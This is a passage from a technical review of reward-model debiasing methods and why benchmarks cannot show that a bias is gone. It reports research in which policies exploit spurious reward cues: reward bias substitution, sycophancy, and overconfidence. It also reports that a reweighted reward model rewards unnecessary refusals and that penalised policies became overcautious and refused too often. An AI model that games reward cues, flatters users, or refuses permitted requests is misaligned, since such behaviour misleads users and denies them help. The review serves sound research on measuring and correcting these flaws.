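Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of biases in Skywork's preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a structured format such as a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. To counter such patterns, they took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, for instance by making that answer longer or vaguer. They then fine-tuned reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

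Averaged over the five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people favoured the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

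The rises are explained by the design of the new pairs, in which the answer with the added feature always loses. The reward model therefore learns to penalise the feature, although the aim was for it to ignore the feature. The original models favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so a penalty moved them away from human judgement. Including pairs in which both answers have the feature would avoid teaching the model this penalty.

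The Robust Reward Model of Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also adds training pairs, but without targeting a named feature. The new pairs reuse answers written for other prompts. In some, an answer that fits the prompt is labeled better than an unrelated one. In others, both answers are unrelated to the prompt and the pair is labeled a tie. A model that rewards length or polish regardless of the prompt does badly on the ties. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the Robust Reward Model at 84.2% on RewardBench, with 65.6% on Chat Hard. The paper's table has no ordinary reward model with the same base and training data, so it doesn't show how much the added pairs helped.

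Developers can also keep the pairs they have and change how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculate the weights from the effect they want on RM-Bench:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, in this case Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs.
2. They sample many slightly altered versions of its weights that still fit the training data well.
3. For every training pair, they measure how its loss varies across these versions together with the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
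4. They solve for the pair weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two.
5. They retrain the model from the start with those weights.

The third step produces a number called a susceptibility. For a benchmark loss $\phi$, a training pair's loss $\ell_j$ and the average training loss $L$, it is

$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - L).$$

If the versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well tend to do badly on Hard, the covariance is negative and $\chi_j$ is positive. Giving that pair more weight would then increase the Hard loss, so the method tends to give it less. About 5.3% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, Wang, Donoway and Murfet swapped the chosen and rejected answers, which trains the model against the recorded preference.

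The weights tended to be lower where the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, but the correlation was only −0.23. Weights based on length alone overshot the target and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 far more. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, without being recalculated.

### Changing the training

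ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length. Both use the same internal representation, and training fits the sum of their scores to the preference labels. Additional loss terms strengthen the correlation between the length head's score and response length, and weaken that correlation for the quality head. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses the quality score.

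A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words score 1, 2 and 1, the correlation between score and length is zero, even though the score depends entirely on length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes penalising mutual information, which is zero only when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other.

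Their method, called DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. For each pair $i$, the classifier receives $h_i$, the difference between the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. It predicts the label $b_i$, which records whether the chosen answer is the longer one. With $q$ for the classifier's probability and $B$ for the number of pairs in a batch, the reward model minimises

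$$\text{Bradley–Terry loss} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big].$$

The bracket compares the probability of the true label with the probabilities of labels from the whole batch. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half the batch and the classifier gives the true label a probability of 90%. The bracket is then $\ln 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) = 1.10$. If the classifier can only guess, giving each label 50%, the bracket is zero. The reward model therefore lowers its loss by changing its internal vectors so that the classifier can't predict length from them, while the classifier keeps training to do so. Even if the classifier fails, the vectors may still contain information about length that a larger classifier might find.

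Li, Cheng and colleagues also tested DIR on biases they had planted themselves, so the cues were known to be spurious. They added training pairs in which an answer with bold text beat the same answer without it, and similar pairs for lists. An ordinary reward model trained on this data favoured the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

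After training with the length-corrected reward model, a Llama policy's average on nine tests of knowledge and skill rose from 62.8 to 66.2. About three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, on which an ordinary Skywork reward model also produced a large gain.

Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, deals with several features at once. It treats changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as a group of operations that should leave the reward unchanged. In practice, it measures features $\phi_j$ of both answers and calculates their similarity:

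$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\phi_j(y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi_j(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly the similarity $K$ falls as the answers differ more on feature $j$. $K$ is 1 when the answers match on every feature and near 0 when they differ greatly on all of them. Training subtracts $\lambda_1 K$ from the chosen answer's score lead before calculating the Bradley–Terry loss, which gives more weight to pairs where the features cannot explain the preference. A second term penalises the squared correlation between the scores and each feature within a batch.

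The first of these effects is small at the published settings, where $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair whose chosen answer leads by 0.8, raising $K$ from 0 to 1 increases the pair's influence on the model by about 7%. The choice of features is also questionable because, besides length and sycophancy, Ye and colleagues have GPT-4o rate creativity and helpfulness, and many developers would want a reward model to reward helpfulness.

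PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench. An ordinary model trained on the same kind of data mixture scored 84.7%.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual pairs during training to decide how much each preference pair should count. Simple rules produce versions of the chosen answer with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. At each training step, the program compares the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, $m$, with the lead of each edited version, $m_k$. The pair's sensitivity $s$ and its weight $w$ are

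$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m - m_k| + \mu\,(\text{share of edits with } m_k < 0), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s),$$

where $K$ is now the number of edited versions and $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for a reversed ranking.

Suppose the chosen answer leads by 0.8, and two edited versions lead by 0.5 and −0.1. The lead falls by 0.3 and 0.9, an average of 0.6, and half the edits reverse the ranking. With $\mu = 0.2$, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the pair gets 30% of its normal weight. If the model later learns to rank this pair by content, the sensitivity falls and the pair's weight rises again.

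When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the sensitivities once, before training, the model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% for a model with no correction. Recalculating them throughout training raised the score to 73.1%. A drawback is that the weights depend on the scale of the scores. If a model's score differences are large, many pairs can get the minimum weight even if the model relies on style no more than another model does.

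### Editing the model's internals

A trained reward model turns each prompt and answer into a vector $h$, and its final layer turns the vector into a score. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in that vector space that corresponds to a bias, and remove it. For length, they take the average vector of padded correct answers, subtract the average vector of short correct answers, and scale the difference to length 1. Calling the result $p$, the edited vector is

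$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the padded answers average $(4, 5)$ and the short ones $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the final layer scores a vector as $0.5h_1 + 0.25h_2$, a short answer with $h = (2, 1)$ gets 1.25 and a padded version of it with $h = (5, 5)$ gets 3.75.

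For the short answer, $p \cdot h = 2$, and subtracting $2p = (1.2, 1.6)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. For the padded one, $p \cdot h = 7$, and subtracting $7p = (4.2, 5.6)$ also leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. Both answers now score 0.25, so the padding no longer affects the score.

The edit can also weaken a useful signal, and it does so more when the bias overlaps more with that signal. Suppose correctness adds $(1, 0)$ to an answer's vector, and this addition was worth 0.5 points before the edit. Because $(1, 0)$ overlaps with $p$, the projection turns it into $(0.64, -0.48)$, which is worth only 0.2 points.

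This may be why the method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The effect also varies between models. One test measured whether reward models prefer confident wording when they rank the right answer first. Removing a confidence direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A half-strength edit left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

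In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons, the single numbers that make up each layer's activity. Their method, CIRM, targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. Using 500 RewardBench pairs, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. Whenever the model scores an answer, they set each of those neurons to its median value, so it is the same for every answer. This changes less than 2% of neurons, mostly in early layers.

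### When Hard rises and Easy falls

RM-Bench is a useful test for these methods because the correct answer has the richer style in its Easy comparisons and the plainer style in its Hard comparisons. The table gives published accuracies, in percent, without and with each correction. The second DIR row instead compares a weak correction ($\lambda = 1$) with a strong one ($\lambda = 10$).

| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
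|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| Local regression, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Local regression, GRM-Gemma2-2B | 86.7 → 69.5 | 71.5 → 70.2 | 45.7 → 67.0 | 68.0 → 68.9 |
| Pair weights, three targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| Pair weights, fifteen targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 66.9 → 68.6 |
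| DIR for length and sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 → 88.0 | 72.8 → 75.1 | 39.9 → 46.9 | 67.3 → 70.0 |
| DIR for length, weak → strong, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9 → 74.9 | 73.6 → 71.3 | 47.9 → 64.4 | 69.4 → 70.2 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 69.0 → 73.1 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 72.2 → 74.2 |
| CIRM, FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 71.2 |
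| CIRM, GRM-Gemma2-2B | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 | 68.0 → 68.6 |

Shinoda and colleagues' results for the local regression on FsfairX show the trade-off most clearly. Hard accuracy rose by 30 points and Easy accuracy fell by 29. Before the correction, the model was 39 points more accurate when the right answer had the richer style. Afterwards, it was 20 points more accurate when the right answer had the plainer style. On the bell-curve model used earlier for RM-Bench, a bonus for rich style of 0.60 standard deviations became a penalty of 0.30. The correction cut the size of the bias by about half and reversed its direction, but average accuracy stayed the same and so doesn't reflect either change.

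Strengthening DIR's correction has a similar effect, though the small rise in the average is doubtful. The paper's table lists an average of 69.4 for the weak correction, but the three accuracies average 70.1, so the table contains an error and the true gain may be close to zero. Li, Cheng and colleagues also found that the strong correction substantially lowered RewardBench accuracy, and they use the weak one in their main experiments.

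A drop in accuracy on Easy matters in practice because the longer answer is often the right one. Bu and colleagues' method also penalises the correlation between score and length. According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues observed that earlier length corrections often overcorrect and then perform poorly downstream. A developer should therefore test any length correction on prompts where people want a detailed answer.

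The pair weights of Wang, Donoway and Murfet lower Easy accuracy by design, since their target includes a higher Easy loss. RM-Bench serves as both the target and the test, so a gain on Hard partly reflects fitting to the benchmark. The version with fifteen targets, which sets separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt, did better on RM-Bench than the version with three targets but worse elsewhere. Its RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the three-target version. These figures may be slightly favourable, because the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

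The split accuracies are also averages, and can hide opposite results in different subjects. With three targets, the reweighted model's chat accuracy went from 90.5% to 65.5% on Easy and from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard, so the style bias almost disappeared. But on safety prompts that deserve a full answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% while Hard accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. The wrong answer to these prompts is a refusal, which is usually short. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop in Easy accuracy to a small class of training pairs whose rejected answer is a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. The overall Easy score fell by 14 points, but that figure alone would not show a developer that the model had become much more likely to reward unnecessary refusals.

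### Methods that claim to avoid the trade

DynaCF has the strongest published evidence of a gain on Hard without a loss on Easy. Its accuracy on Normal also rises. The two answers in a Normal comparison share a style, so this rise suggests that the model improved at judging content. Under the bell-curve model, about half of the gain on Hard comes from better judgement and half from a weaker style bonus. On Easy, better judgement raises accuracy and the weaker bonus lowers it by about as much. The combined DIR correction for length and sycophancy shows much the same pattern.

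Neither method has removed the bias. DynaCF's smaller model is still 41 points more accurate on Easy than on Hard. Liu, Miao and colleagues report a single figure for each model, with no estimate of how much it would vary if they retrained the model. In the five runs by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reweighted one. If DynaCF's results vary as much, luck is unlikely to explain the smaller model's 8.7-point gain but could explain the larger model's 4.6-point gain.

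Shinoda and colleagues also claim to avoid the trade-off, but CIRM changed the scores so little that they are weak evidence for the claim. On FsfairX, Hard accuracy fell slightly. Their evidence from trained policies is stronger. They used each reward model to label training pairs for a policy, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policy's answers with its own. In three of four combinations of reward model and policy, CIRM raised both the plain and the length-adjusted win rate. The length penalty raised the adjusted win rate further but lowered the plain one in all four.

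SteerRM (2026), a method from another group, uses a sparse autoencoder to find internal features linked to Markdown and suppresses them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet report that in the best result from its main experiment, Hard accuracy rose by 10.3 points but Easy accuracy fell by 5.5, and the average rose by 1.6.

### Pairs that favour the bias and pairs that oppose it

Most benchmarks don't have RM-Bench's matched styles, but an evaluator can divide their pairs by a feature such as length. A pair is bias-aligned if the chosen answer has more of the feature and bias-opposed if it has less. A model that relies on length should do better on the aligned pairs. A successful correction should raise accuracy on the opposed pairs without lowering it much on the aligned ones.

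Shinoda and colleagues did this for RewardBench. These are FsfairX's accuracies:

| Correction | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | RewardBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

The local regression lowers accuracy by 1.7 points on the aligned pairs and raises it by 8.0 points on the opposed pairs. CIRM does not change the 17-point gap between the two groups.

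The same regression on the same reward model raised the RewardBench total by 3.4 points but left the RM-Bench average unchanged. RM-Bench has equal numbers of Easy and Hard comparisons, so if a method replaces one bias with its opposite, gains on one set largely cancel losses on the other. In RewardBench, the chosen answer is the longer one in only about 37% of pairs, according to counts from Vu and colleagues. When the chosen answer is shorter more often than longer, almost any method that lowers a model's scores for long answers raises its accuracy, even if the method overcorrects.

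The two groups also differ in more than length. RewardBench's mathematics pairs are nearly all opposed and most of its chat pairs are aligned, so a gap between the groups can reflect skill at mathematics rather than bias. Comparing the groups within each section reduces this problem. Some groups are too small to use. For bold text, every small model and correction in Shinoda and colleagues' results scores either 66.67% or 100% on the opposed pairs, which suggests there are only about three such pairs.

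### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Papers on length bias often report the correlation between score and length over all the answers in a benchmark. This pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a yes-or-no question has answers of 20 and 40 words that score 3 and 2, and an essay question has answers of 300 and 600 words that score 6 and 5. The pooled rank correlation is +0.6, even though the model scores the shorter answer higher on both questions.

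Only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect which answer a reward model picks. Adding 10 to every score for the yes-or-no question in the example would make the pooled correlation −1 without changing any choice. A debiasing method can likewise lower the pooled correlation by shifting all of a prompt's scores up or down by the same amount, while the bias that affects choices remains.

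Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's scores on RM-Bench have a correlation close to zero with length, tone and sycophancy. Yet style still has a large effect on which answer scores higher, because PRISM's accuracy is 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard, a gap of almost 44 points. Its average of 71.0% is no better than the 71.3% that Shinoda and colleagues measured for FsfairX, an ordinary reward model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data.

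DIR lowered the pooled correlation on RM-Bench only from 0.53 to 0.47. The ordinary model's correlation of 0.53 is surprising because the chosen answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). Differences between RM-Bench's prompts may explain part of the correlation.

Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward both pooled across prompts and within prompts. On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered DeBERTa's pooled correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. The same edit raised the pooled correlation from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalises padding on mathematics problems. To measure the correlation within prompts, they sampled 64 answers to each of 512 everyday instructions. The mean absolute correlation across five reward models fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on these instructions, and from 0.076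 to 0.007 on mathematics problems. The edit for everyday instructions needed a new length direction calculated from similar prompts, so a direction found on one kind of prompt may not work on another.

### Showing that accuracy has not suffered

Papers often cite the lack of a significant drop in accuracy as evidence that a correction did no harm. This evidence is weak because, with few test items, even a large drop can fail to be significant. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any drop is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The evaluator assumes that the true drop is at least as large as the margin and accepts the method only if the data make this assumption implausible.

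Fein and colleagues used this test with a margin of five percentage points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across their five reward models fell 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%, after they removed the length direction. The p-value was below 0.001, so a true loss of five points or more is very unlikely.

The result doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. If the normal approximation holds, a p-value below 0.001 means that the observed loss of 0.8 points is at least 3.1 standard errors below the 5-point margin. The standard error is then at most $(5 - 0.8)/3.1 = 1.4$ points, and the data rule out a true loss of more than about 3 points at the 95% level. With a one-point margin, the same observed loss would pass only if the standard error were at most about 0.12 points.

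Fein and colleagues chose a margin of five points because that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. A developer who picked the top model for its accuracy might not accept a drop to fifth place. A better margin is the largest loss the developer would accept in return for removing the bias, which may be one point for a mild bias and five for a serious one. The developer should also apply this margin to the reward model they intend to use, because one model can have a large loss even when the average loss over five models is small.

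An unedited model passes any non-inferiority test, so the test must be paired with a measure of the bias itself. For length bias, that measure could be the within-prompt correlation or the accuracy on Easy and Hard comparisons. Its sampling error needs the same care as that of the accuracy loss.

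## Why a benchmark score cannot show that a bias is gone

A debiasing method can preserve accuracy, bring the measured bias close to zero and still make the trained policy worse. Benchmarks measure accuracy and bias on answers collected beforehand. A policy trained on the corrected scores writes different answers, and the corrected reward model may give higher scores to those that contain another cue. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this effect, in which correcting one bias moves the policy towards other cues that the reward model still rewards.

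For example, a language model that is unsure of an answer often writes more, because it adds qualifications and alternatives. If a developer penalises length, the policy can shorten its answers by dropping the qualifications. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, so dropping the qualifications both reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the score for confidence. A benchmark result would show only that the scores no longer correlate with length.

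Researchers already knew of a similar gap in uncorrected reward models. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes learned rewards that had minimal test error but produced poor policies when optimised. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a good policy, but that no single bound on the error is low enough in every case. Lamparth and colleagues ask what a test set can show about the correction itself.

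### What can happen after a correction

Let $r$ be the reward model's original score, $r'$ the corrected score and $R$ the true reward. Suppose a developer trains two policies from the same reference policy with the same KL weight $\beta$, one on $r$ (call it $\pi$) and one on $r'$ (call it $\pi'$). For each spurious cue $\phi_j$ that the correction did not target, and for quality, the changes are

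$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R].$$

These two quantities define the possible outcomes:

| | Other spurious cues unchanged | Some other spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | Success | Success with a side effect |
| **Quality stays the same** | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| **Quality falls** | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

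Suppose a length correction raises average quality from 6.0 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale, while the share of answers that flatter the user rises from 20% to 30%. The correction is then a success with a side effect. If flattery rose by the same amount but quality fell to 5.7, the result would be harmful substitution. If quality fell while flattery stayed at 20%, it would be overcorrection.

The labels can mislead in two ways. They don't depend on whether the other cue increases or decreases, so a length correction that also made answers less flattering would count as having a side effect. They also don't depend on the targeted cue, so a correction that halved the length of the answers without changing quality or other cues would count as "no effect", even if the developer wanted shorter answers. A paper should therefore report the changes themselves along with the label.

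### Four policies with the same benchmark results

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark can reliably tell four of these outcomes apart. They define a benchmark as any calculation based on the test answers' original scores, corrected scores, true rewards and cue values. This includes accuracy, RM-Bench's style splits, correlations with length and any combination of these. Allowing the true rewards makes the result stronger, because real benchmarks don't have them.

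The theorem states that for any $\beta$ there are a test set, a reward model, a correction, a true reward and a list of cues for which four reference policies give

$$B_1 = B_2 = B_3 = B_4 \quad \text{for every benchmark } B,$$

while the four outcomes are success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection.

A small example shows why. Describe each answer by its length, confidence and quality, all in standard deviations from the average. The true reward is quality alone. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length:

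$$r = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{quality}, \qquad r' = \text{confidence} + \text{quality}.$$

In the test set, the three features are independent and each follows a bell curve. The correction lowers the correlation between score and length from 0.58 to zero and raises accuracy on random pairs from 69.6% to 75.0%, so a developer would reasonably call it a success.

In the reference policy's answers, however, the features may be correlated. If those answers also follow bell curves, the optimal policy shifts each feature's average by the sum of that feature's covariances with the rewarded features, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, average quality before the correction is 1 plus the correlation between length and quality. After the correction it is 1, because length is no longer rewarded. The same calculation works for confidence.

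| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | Average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

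Policy C's longer answers are better and more hedged than its shorter ones. Rewarding length therefore pushed the policy towards better, more hedged answers. The correction removes that pressure, so quality falls and confidence rises. The benchmark results are the same for all four policies because the benchmark does not take the reference policy as an input.

The published proof uses the same construction with slightly different numbers, and it cuts off the bell curves at a large value to keep the scores bounded. Its correlation between length and confidence is positive, so the other cue falls in the two cases where it changes. This still counts as redirection in the proof, although a developer might welcome the drop.

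The outcome of a correction also depends on the answers used to fit it. Lamparth and colleagues simulate a reward model whose score includes terms for length and length squared. When a straight-line correction is fitted on answers of average length, it subtracts a length bonus, and the outcome is harmful substitution. When it is fitted on answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, where the score falls as length increases, it adds a length bonus, and the outcome is success with a side effect.

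Corrections often also change the scale of the scores, which affects the policy but not accuracy. In the example above, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the test scores from 1.73 to 1.41. A correction can also increase the spread if the length bonus was partly cancelling other parts of the score. Some of the change in a policy may therefore come from weaker or stronger optimisation rather than from removing the cue.

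### What evidence would be enough

A companion theorem states that $\Delta J$ and the $\Delta_j$ are sufficient to identify the outcome if the evaluator knows which cues are spurious. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, namely quality and the other cues in answers from policies optimised with and without the correction. It also applies to DPO, because it needs only the two policies.

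Measured changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it lies within a margin of error, such as 1.96 standard errors. Tracking more cues produces more false alarms. If five independent cues had not really changed, at least one would still exceed that margin about 23% of the time. They accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

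The first theorem has an exception when the test answers come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known. An evaluator can then estimate the outcome without training anything. Weighting the sampled answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ and by $e^{r'/\beta}$, with the weights rescaled for each prompt, gives estimates of $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$. This works poorly under strong optimisation, when a single high-scoring answer can outweigh all the others.

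### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in actual training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}.$$

The twelve runs used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each penalty. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

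To measure accuracy and confidence, the researchers asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with open-ended answers, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether the answers matched the official ones. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the policies' answers and counted how often a policy changed a right answer to a wrong one.

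| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
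| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both got worse under the strongest penalty. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage.

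Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at penalty 8 as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality and stated confidence as the other cue. The policy's overconfidence, the gap between its average stated confidence and its accuracy, was 24 points without the penalty and 43 points with it. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher stated confidence for only 4. If the four-point rise in confidence didn't count, the label would change to overcorrection, but the penalty would be just as harmful.

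The size of the harm is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at penalty 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without the penalty. At penalty 4, most of the changes could be due to chance.

Lamparth and colleagues also did not test one step in the explanation, that the reward model favoured confident answers from these policies, though they expect it did from earlier work on reward models. They did not count refusals either. A policy that declined more questions would also lose accuracy, though they think this is unlikely. They measured accuracy and confidence on trivia questions, whereas the definitions above compare the policies on the prompts used for training. The penalised reward has no benchmark score, so the experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm but not that a benchmark would have missed it.

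Lamparth and colleagues cite some support from Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three other policies of seven or eight billion parameters with the same kind of penalty but a different reward model. Win rates still fell late in training, and the policies had become overcautious and refused too often. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised policy.

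### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections. Huang and colleagues use local regression to subtract the average score for each length, and Fein and colleagues remove a length direction from the model's internal vectors. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied selected the one it scored highest, with and without a correction.

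On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the regression lowered the average absolute pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and the average correlation within a prompt rose from 0.103 to 0.116. In the table, a win rate above 50% means that a judge preferred the answers chosen with the correction more often, after an adjustment for length.

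| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: original | After regression | After removing direction | Win rate: regression | Win rate: removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
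| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The regression made all three Skywork models prefer short answers instead of long ones. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, it had the opposite effect and left all five models preferring longer answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on those problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A developer can avoid part of this failure by measuring the within-prompt correlation on any test set with several answers per prompt, but that correlation didn't predict the outcome either. Removing the length direction brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero, yet the model's win rate of 46.2% is the lowest in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest correlation after the regression, but its choices improved slightly.

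The regression's effects on win rate are small, and the length adjustment in the win rate is imperfect. One model's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Lamparth and colleagues measured no cues besides length, so they can't tell whether the losses come from substitution or overcorrection. They also used the regression's default strength instead of tuning it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues got better results in their own tests, where training DPO policies on the corrected scores raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. Three of the researchers behind the re-test had also helped develop the competing method, although they report that method's failure on AllenAI-Llama-8B.

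### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then checked the evidence reported in 30 published works on reducing bias, and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success.

- In five works, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of them, the local regression and the removal of the length direction, the evidence comes from the re-test above.
- Twelve works reported better policies but did not measure a full list of other cues. Success, success with a side effect and harmful substitution all remain possible, because a single measure of quality can miss a loss elsewhere.
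- Thirteen works did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. They include PRISM, DIR and the pair-weighting method of Wang, Donoway and Murfet.

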